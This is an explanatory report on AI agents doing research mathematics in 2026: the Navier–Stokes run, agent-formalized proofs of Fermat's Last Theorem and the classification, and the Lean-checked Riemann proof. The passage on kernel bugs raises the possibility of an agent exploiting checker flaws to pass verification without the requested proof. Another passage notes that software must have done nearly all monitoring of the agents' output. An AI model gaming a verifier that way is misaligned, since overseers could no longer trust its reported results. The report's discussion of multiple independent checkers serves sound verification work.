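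Much of the agents' text was probably wasted, though. Agents that run the same model tend to have the same ideas, so thousands of them can explore the same dead end. A mathematician also draws on decades of experience, whereas a new agent starts with what the model learned in training and whatever other agents have written down for it. I would not try to convert agent hours into mathematician hours, and I would treat the 440 working years only as the total time the agents ran.

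The number of hours worked cannot by itself explain the result. Ten specialists working full time since Leray's paper would have put in more than 900 working years, about twice the agents' total, and the field has surely had more than ten specialists. But their work was spread over nine decades, and for most of that time the best methods did not exist. OpenAI's agents did all their work within one week, when a promising method was available and the company had a reason to hurry.

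Working around the clock was a fairly small part of the agents' advantage. An agent that never stops works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week, and six times as long as Poincaré, who worked four hours a day. Copying the agent multiplied those hours by up to 10,000.

The volume of text also matters for safety. The agents wrote nearly 100 billion words on this problem, and someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need more than 3,000 years to read them all. OpenAI says it monitored the agents throughout, but software must have done nearly all of that monitoring.

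### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the method both teams used

The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on closely related problems, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026), their breakthrough came on August 15. A week later they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Quanta quotes Buckmaster calling the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair were still trying to make it readable when the rumour spread.

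If both had worked full time for a year, they would have put in about 4,000 hours, against the agents' 880,000. This isn't a fair comparison, because nobody has published how much computation the pair used, and they proved a different theorem. The models also differed. The pair used Claude and Codex, running Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI had a model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. The better model may therefore account for much of the difference in speed, leaving less to be explained by the number of copies.

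Both teams owed a great deal to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method builds a flow by adding one small, rapidly varying correction after another. Writing about Buckmaster and Alpöge's results, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that the slower parts of the flow amplify the faster ones exponentially, while the faster ones barely disturb the slower ones (Tao 2026).

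Laín-Sanclemente (2026) gives the steps in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*. One writes the flow as an endless sum of layers, each much smaller and faster than the one before. Over the short time that matters for layer n, layer n−1 hardly changes, so one can treat it as fixed. One then arranges for the effect of each layer on itself to be negligible. This leaves a list of ordinary differential equations that describe only how each layer moves, stretches and grows. The outside force introduces each new layer and absorbs the small errors, and the existing layer makes the new one grow. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but their force was too rough for the Clay problem, and the missing step was to make it smooth.

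Accounts differ on how closely OpenAI's proof follows this method. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes the strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Laín-Sanclemente, who works with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, lists OpenAI among the method's users. The pulses fit the method, since a tiny outside force starts each one, the surrounding flow amplifies it, and later pulses are finer than earlier ones. But the core of the vortex keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, only becoming more slender, which is more like the rival "self-similar" approach.

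### The dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results late on September 7, sooner than they had planned, and OpenAI announced its own the next morning. In a statement reported by Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method for the full problem. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts the pair had been putting into Codex. By his account, quoted by Willison, he got no answer to that question.

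Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the allegation. He said that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, although Scientific American adds that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but does not rule it out, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

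The two sides also give different accounts of the credit OpenAI offered. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI was willing to have Buckmaster write a paper on its result, but without Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. OpenAI has since recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

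Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort. The rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved any Millennium problem, but it suggested that such problems were within reach and made it worth spending millions of dollars to find out. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unfixed flaw can be enough to make someone set agents looking for it.

The run still relied on other people for published mathematics, a rumour, and staff judgement about which problem to pursue and which ideas to pass on. But relying on others restrains a mathematician only when they can refuse to help. Ramanujan needed Hardy to answer his letter, whereas Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method, and Buckmaster and Alpöge could not take back the rumour. OpenAI therefore got much of the benefit of having colleagues without needing their consent.

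All this applies to a general-purpose model with a copy of the internet and well-connected owners. Somebody would have had to give a strict mathematics-only AI the equations, and it would then have had to invent the layers or another method. A loose version trained on research papers could have had the method in its training data, but not the rumour. Nobody has shown that 10,000 copies of either could have found the proof.

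The September theorem also left open whether a fluid can stop being smooth without an outside force, which the official prize problem allows in its versions about breakdown. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that it can, again with heavy use of AI and with a formalization in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they computed an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu they also wrote a readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without a force.

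The pair had gone further than OpenAI's September theorem within about ten weeks. Their success suggests that two people who knew the subject well could still compete with a company that had far more machines. It doesn't show that 10,000 agents were unnecessary, because Tao does not say how much computation the pair used.

### More agents or faster agents

By Amdahl's law, the speed-up from N agents is S = 1/((1−p) + p/N), where p is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves. If 2% of the work has to happen in order, then p = 0.98, and the speed-up from 10,000 agents is 1/(0.02 + 0.000098) ≈ 49.8. The speed-up could not exceed 50 however many agents OpenAI added.

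| Share of work that has to happen in order | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2% | 33.6 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 999 |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to Navier–Stokes. If it is the middle one, a single agent would have needed about 4,400 hours, or six months without a break. The 10,000 agents would have finished in 88 hours but used 200 times as many agent-hours as the single agent. That is very wasteful, but it makes sense for a company that thinks somebody else is about to publish.

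Serial speed works differently. If every agent ran twice as fast, and the code it ran did too, the 88 hours would become 44 whatever the value of p. The most important serial steps in this run are easy to see. The agents needed the Euler solution before they could use it on Navier–Stokes, the staff needed results from each group before they could combine them, and GPT-6 Astra needed a proof before it could finish formalizing one. That last step took 17 of the 105 hours in total. (The Fermat case covers how agents divide up a formal proof.)

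Amdahl's law also assumes that the work is known in advance, but in research it usually isn't. Much of the benefit of extra agents is that one of them might try something that works. If each has an independent chance q of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one of N agents finds it is 1 − (1−q)^N. With q = 1/10,000, that chance rises from about 1% with a hundred agents to 63% with 10,000, and this increase matters more than finishing sooner.

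But copies of one model are not independent. If they all overlook the same idea, q is zero for all of them and adding more copies doesn't help. OpenAI's staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, presumably for this reason.

### What extra computation bought in two smaller cases

A month before the Navier–Stokes run, Anthropic found a similar mixture of waste and success on a much smaller scale. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do.

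Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs). They raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2% but did not prove the hypothesis. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

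Anthropic published a breakdown of what the 60 subagents did. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to come up with new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first paper. Checking was easy to divide among many subagents, but only two did the central reasoning. More copies would have produced more checks and suggestions without necessarily making those two faster. The 30 failures may also have been necessary, since nobody could have known beforehand which subagents would succeed.

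Most of Sumner's later messages were encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude's advance still relied on human mathematics, combining recent work by several number theorists with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Anthropic revised its post three days later to credit another of these number theorists, Aryan, although Claude's subagents had downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was new.

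The First Proof test gives a better idea of what extra money buys, because several systems attempted the same problems. For its third batch, in October 2026, mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and about thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra and several other models many times and has them check the work, solved nine for $1,888.

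Astra's solutions therefore cost about $5 each, and ProofCouncil's about $210. If we treat ProofCouncil as Astra with more computation, which is only roughly right, the two extra solutions cost $926 each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the two systems also differed in their models and tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra program. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five systems, including these two, could also search the web.

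The other systems show that extra computation does not always help. Humanize, which ran an open-weight model called Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved no problems. MerLean used Astra as one of its two models and solved four, three fewer than Astra alone. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil spent $3,200 to solve seven problems, while Astra solved seven for $36 in October. The problems were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but using a better model seems to have helped much more than making many extra calls to an older one.

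Computing costs thus replace the working day as a limit. First Proof's organisers worry that these costs could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". The internal model has no public price, so Willison used that of GPT-6 Astra and priced all 300 billion tokens at $15 million. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. Spread over 440 working years, that is about $15,000 a year, far less than a university pays a mathematician. Costs were also falling. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the results OpenAI released in October took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each.

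Even when agents' working hours are cheap, their owner decides what they work on. Martínez-Zoroa could spend years after his 2021 dissertation on an approach that most of the field was not pursuing. OpenAI's agents worked on the other Millennium problems for only a few days before the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was a better use of the machines.

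## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: dividing a proof among many agents

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes mostly worked alone, and only one group of them had to succeed. But formalizing a long proof requires every piece to be finished and to fit with the others. In August 2026 dozens of copies of Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The successful run took 11 days. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents could not keep track of one another's work, a problem that large groups of mathematicians have had too.

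### One man in an attic and a hundred people in journals

In 1986 the number theorist Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are curves with equations such as y² = x³ − x. Andrew Wiles, then at Princeton, spent the next seven years proving the part of the conjecture he needed, working mostly in his attic. He told almost nobody, and he published a stock of nearly finished papers a little at a time so that colleagues wouldn't wonder what he was doing.

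Wiles chose to depend on other people about as little as a professional mathematician can, but he still needed them to check his proof. He announced it in June 1993. According to Anthropic, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months into the checking. Wiles spent a year on the repair, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and had almost given up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work. Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the proof published in 1995 ran to 129 pages and took months to verify.

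The classification of finite simple groups was a much more collaborative project. A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers do not break down into smaller factors. The theorem sorts all the finite ones into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

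With so many authors, it was hard to know what was finished. Daniel Gorenstein, who had done more than anyone to plan the work, mistakenly announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. He believed the case of the "quasithin" groups was done, but Geoffrey Mason, who had written a long manuscript about them, had never finished the proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually supplied it. Their proof appeared in 2004 and, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) notes, took 1,221 pages.

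By then mathematicians were also worried about losing the people who understood the proof. Gorenstein had started to rewrite it as a single series of books with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, but he died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. By the mid-2010s the leading experts were in their late sixties or older. If they died before finishing the books, later mathematicians would still have the 15,000 pages, but perhaps nobody could explain how they fit together.

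Wiles and the group theorists faced different limits. Wiles had only one working lifetime and could do only one thing at a time. The hundred group theorists had more working time between them, but their knowledge was divided among them, and they had no shared record of which parts had a finished proof.

### Claude's eleven days

Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The British research funder EPSRC gave him £1 million for five years to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which would still fall short of a complete formal proof. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says that he and at least five colleagues spent most of 2025 defining one space of functions and proving that it is finite-dimensional, a result known since the 1960s.

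Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a research group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run began in the early hours of August 7 and proved the theorem at 10 pm on August 17. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other Lean and no mathematics. They occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

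The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems, so the agents proved almost two a minute on average. It is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. At the 41 tokens a second estimated for OpenAI's agents, a single copy would have needed more than four and a half years to write 6 billion tokens, close to the length of Buzzard's grant.

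The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* priced the output at $300,000, using the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a public model roughly comparable to the internal one. That figure leaves out the text the agents read and the earlier attempts.

The agents relied heavily on human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and they adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project on part of the theorem. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that the agents' main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. Human formalizers had already dealt with the smaller ones. He writes that, as far as he can tell, the result follows the early literature faithfully and "adds nothing" to it.

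The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some large prime p. Then one can write down an elliptic curve, the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Barry Mazur's work shows that the curve's points of order p form a system that does not split into smaller ones, which is necessary for the later steps. Wiles's theorem shows that the curve is modular, meaning it matches a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ribet's then implies that a matching modular form of an especially simple type exists. But there are no forms of that type, so the curve doesn't exist, and therefore neither do a, b and c.

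This proof is easy to divide, because someone working on Mazur's part needs to know exactly what to prove, but not how anyone will prove Wiles's part.

### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that the agents in its initial attempts had some early success, but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory where Peng's group works, adds that they duplicated work. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and when it runs out of room it has to continue from notes or a summary. It can therefore lose track of what it was doing, and it may also never be told what the other agents have done.

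Adding copies makes this worse. If each of n agents has to keep up with all the others, n(n − 1)/2 pairs have to stay in touch, which is 1,770 for 60 agents and about 50 million for 10,000. A shared record avoids the need for these pairs to stay in touch, since each agent only has to keep up with the record.

The obvious way for agents to share a proof is to keep it in a set of Lean files, with "sorry" marking each gap they need to fill. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why this breaks down as a project grows. Agents who edit the same files interfere with one another. When an agent changes one file, Lean also has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the change is to a proof and not to a statement. Large projects therefore pass all changes through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, adding agents soon brings little further benefit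 if they all have to wait their turn at one step.

Prove2Me, the platform that Peng built with Chen and others, keeps statements and proofs apart. Each theorem statement goes on its own "card", which nobody can edit once it is published. Proofs are separate files. A proof may use the statement on any other card, even one that nobody has proved yet. Suppose that an agent proves theorem T using statements A, B and C. Lean has then checked that

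if A, B and C are true, then T is true.

Other agents can prove A, B and C in any order without opening the proof of T. Once they finish, the platform marks T as proved. The links between cards form a dependency graph with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top, and agents can pick their jobs from its open cards. The graph must not contain loops, or A could rest on B while B rested on A. Anthropic's team checked for loops after the run.

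Every card also has a searchable description in ordinary language. Without one, several agents may formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways. The platform therefore instructs agents to search before posting anything new.

During the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. Lean does not accept proofs of false statements, so a false statement could not have become part of the finished proof, but agents might have wasted days trying to prove one while others built on it.

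It is hard to say how much of the success was due to Prove2Me. The Next Web concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account does not go that far, and it also mentions a new harness, the software that runs the agents. Chen and colleagues are more careful about a similar comparison. Six agents on their platform wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for one textbook, while an earlier project elsewhere used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines for another. But the six agents also ran newer models, and the textbooks were different, so the comparison cannot separate the platform's contribution from the models'.

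### One theorem, from statement to proof

Mathematicians can add points on an elliptic curve, and a nonzero point has order 19 if adding it up 19 times gives zero. One result in the Fermat project, a special case of a theorem of Mazur's, is that no elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a rational point of order 19. (A rational point is one whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions.)

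Any such point would give two rational numbers, b and c, that satisfy a certain complicated equation. The agents' plan was to turn each pair (b, c) into a point on a much simpler curve,

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15,

which has only three rational points. That leaves only a few cases to rule out. The plan needs two separate facts, that the recipe always gives a point on this curve and that the curve has no more than three rational points. Two agents could work on these without reading each other's proofs.

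At 3:13 am on the second day, an agent reviewed the Lean statements. The recipe was x = N/D and y = (S − D²)/(2D²), where N, D and S depend on b and c. The agent put these into the equation of the curve, cleared the fractions and found that the recipe works exactly when

S² = D(4N³ + 4N²D − 36ND² − 59D³).

This matched an identity that had already passed a numerical check. The agent then tested the known points. At (5, 9), the left side of the curve's equation is 81 + 9 = 90 and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. The point (5, −10) also works, and the third point is the one "at infinity" that every elliptic curve has. The agent's claim that there are no others relied on its memory of published work by John Cremona, who has tabulated thousands of such curves.

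This was enough to show that the statements were worth proving, though it didn't prove them. By the end of that day, Lean had accepted a proof of the order-19 case.

Other statements needed more than one try. At 10:10 am on the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and had proved the whole branch above it by 12:54 pm. By then, the theorem at the top of the branch was in its sixth version. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another caught the mistake by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Both were copies of the same model, so the second could easily have missed the mistake too (the case on cheating among AI agents deals with such shared errors).

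The agents were bad at predicting how long things would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, and they finished it at 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, they finished a step marked "weeks" in two hours and sixteen minutes, because an agent had noticed that a proof it wrote on Friday already contained the hard part.

The agents proved the last open statement at 10 pm on the eleventh day, and within seconds the platform had marked everything above it as proved, including the final steps of both Ribet's and Wiles's parts. This was possible only because the agents had already proved the theorems at the top on the assumption that the ones below were true.

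### Why a known proof is easier to divide

People or agents can work on a proof from the top and the bottom at once when somebody has already worked out most of the statements in between, as is the case when they formalize a published proof. In 1987 Wiles could not have handed out the lemmas of his 1995 paper to a thousand copies of himself, because he did not yet know what they were. The Fermat run is therefore much better evidence about checking and writing out proofs than about finding them.

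Formalizing a proof can be hard to speed up even when the proof is already known. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, the journalist 韩 (2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system built at Tsinghua University that formalized four theorems from the classification of finite simple groups. The project had 30,298 formal statements, and the longest chain of statements, each depending on the one before, had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and each level had to wait for the previous one, unlimited agents would be 30,298/458, or about 66, times as fast as one. The team's actual speed-up from running independent tasks in parallel was only 4.2 times, partly because the system made changes one at a time whenever they could affect the rest of the project.

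FormaTheoria was still far faster than people had been. It formalized all four in about seven months, while fifteen people took six years to formalize just one of them, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

In October 2026 the company Axiom announced that it had formalized the entire classification in 24 days. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books behind the work and includes the initial plan that people gave the agents. The agents could not simply copy the published record, and Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from it. The most serious departure was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the published argument was faulty and the project used a different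 one.

This deals with much of the old worry about the classification. Nobody will announce the theorem too early because they wrongly believe a colleague's manuscript is finished, and the proof no longer depends on a few ageing experts to vouch for it. But those experts could also explain why the argument works, which is hard to learn from 43 million lines of Lean.

People also still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once, since the statement is only a couple of lines long. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have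 checked those carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem from them.

### What the copies gained and what they still needed

Running many copies of an AI let the Fermat project do several years of work in 11 days, but it also produced a lot of repetition. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude estimated that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This happened because each agent worked on its own card without waiting for the others. The repetition also makes the proof harder to maintain. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

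Buzzard's project has the opposite priorities. People review every change, and the general parts go into Mathlib, where other mathematicians can build on them. He is also writing a guide that will let people explore the modern proof. He still has that work to do, and he doubts that Anthropic will do it for him.

With Lean, nobody had to trust a referee's judgement, but checking the proof still depended on an institution. When Buzzard, the outside expert, tried to compile the proof on his own machine, it ran out of memory. He told Anthropic, whose work he was checking, that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The code is public, so anyone else with a big enough machine can repeat the check.

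The copies were instances of a general-purpose model, and they used knowledge that a mathematics-only AI would lack, including knowledge of colleagues and their expectations. For example, twenty-five minutes after the theorem closed, someone on the team excitedly asked whether the whole thing was now formalized. An agent decided to send a short, careful reply so that colleagues wouldn't overestimate what the platform had checked.

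Copies of a strict mathematics-only AI could still share a dependency graph, because the Lean statements and the links between them contain only mathematics. Their builders would have to replace the English descriptions with some formal way of searching. The bigger difficulty is that the copies would have no human proof to follow, so they would have to find the intermediate statements themselves, as Wiles did. The Fermat run is no evidence that they could. A loose version trained on research papers might already have learned Wiles's argument from them.

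People have now invented this way of organising the work, so neither version would need to. Peng's group designed the platform, software runs it, and anyone with a suitable agent can use it. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers connected agents from three personal Claude subscriptions to Prove2Me. In three days the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

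## The Riemann proof and OpenAI's October 2026 release: acceptance without referees

The Fermat and classification projects produced formal proofs of theorems that mathematicians already believed. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic released new theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, without sending them to a journal first. Specialists accepted the Riemann proof in about a day, although nobody, including the man who released it, understood all of it. No mathematician could have expected such acceptance before computers could check proofs. What had journals been doing for mathematicians, and how much of it can a computer take over?

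### What a journal does for a mathematician

When a mathematician submits a paper, the editor asks one or more referees to read it, and the rest of the process depends on someone being willing to read the proof. Referees are unpaid specialists who look for mistakes, judge whether the theorem is interesting, and ask the author to explain steps that readers would not follow. Publication then gives the author credit, which universities consider when they hire, and gives everyone else a version to cite and teach from.

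The referees gave up on checking Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales announced his proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It reduced the problem to about 5,000 possible arrangements and used a computer to check them by solving around 100,000 smaller optimisation problems. The text ran to 250 pages, and the programs and data took up 3 gigabytes.

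The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years the head of the panel said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not vouch for all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway. By then Hales had started a project to formalize the proof, using proof assistants older than Lean. He and 21 co-authors finished it in 2014.

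Hales had a job, a famous result and the best journal in his field, but he still needed 16 years to get from announcing a proof to having one that nobody had reason to doubt. He formalized it because refereeing had failed. Alpöge's Riemann proof came out first as a formal proof, with no readable version.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge, who worked on the fluid equations with Buckmaster, released the Riemann proof on Friday, November 20. He had found it with Claude. IANS (2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a 14-part archive of nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean. The archive also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which extends the prediction to a family of functions related to Riemann's. By Alpöge's timeline, the first idea dates from October 6, and he had the proof late on Sunday, November 15. No editor could delay the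 release, but he asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it.

The note did little to persuade anyone. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Ramanujan's letter had to impress Hardy, but a computer could check the Lean files whether or not they impressed anyone, although Alpöge's reputation probably made people download them sooner.

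The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, describes what volunteers had checked. The statement of the theorem came from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it. It states that if Riemann's zeta function ζ is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because ζ is infinite there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.) Dozens of people compiled the archive and got the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that its conclusion was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

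Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, was one of the volunteers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda, which shares no code with Lean's kernel, went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

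Several checkers were necessary because Lean's own checker, its kernel, had recently turned out to have bugs. Lean's developers published two reports on them in August 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this unprompted.

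Breitner's answer to the problem was con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. A bug in Lean's compiler could still introduce errors into the running program, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. Claude wrote con-leche and its reliability proof under Breitner's supervision, so one piece of Claude's work helped to certify another. That would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker, but Lean's official kernel had checked the reliability proof, and nanoda, a checker written by someone else, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

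Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions critics who found that some intermediate definitions in the archive were vacuous, meaning that they had no content. This makes the argument harder to learn from, but it can't make the theorem false, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and Lean checks every step that leads to it, regardless of what the author named things along the way.

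### Masullo's 940 pages

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a proposed 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. 韩 reports that Masullo had worked on it for twelve years. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that it was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford who had taught Masullo, had been studying the draft for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to announce the proof after enough people had read it.

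Masullo's draft therefore had most of what the old system could offer, including an expert willing to spend months on it, but still nobody could say whether it was right. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision. Other mathematicians soon reported problems they had found with the help of AI models, and Vakil said these had to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. A number theorist who blogs under the name Persiflage wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that AI models often report easily fixed errors as serious. He doubted the proof for other reasons, though he had never met Masullo and admitted he could be wrong.

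Unlike Alpöge, Masullo depended on a handful of busy people to establish whether the proof was correct. That doesn't show Masullo's way of working is worse, since a reader who finishes the 940 pages of human argument should understand why the theorem is true, if it is.

Formalization could now free human authors from depending on referees too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers. An author who does this no longer needs a patient referee to confirm that the proof is right, and instead depends on a paid service from an AI company.

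### Reading the proof afterwards

Alpöge had also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language. His announcement put its length at more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be inappropriate to publish such "slop". Many news reports repeated the number. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he said the number was a joke, and gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Even that would take 24 working years to read at ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics.

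Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed in a post that ends, "Now the work on RH can begin." He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case.

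The work began quickly. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it gives some idea of which parts are hard. The last step is classical. Let E(X) be the amount by which a certain weighted count of the primes and their powers, up to X, exceeds its expected value. If ζ had a zero with real part β greater than 1/2, then by a theorem of Edmund Landau's E(X) would keep rising above X^(β−ε), for every small positive ε. So it is enough to prove an upper bound,

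E(X) ≤ C·X^(1/2+ε) for every ε > 0,

where C may depend on ε. No lower bound is needed. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the upper bound, and there the guide is incomplete. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and does not prove any of them outright, so a reader has to take them from the Lean code.

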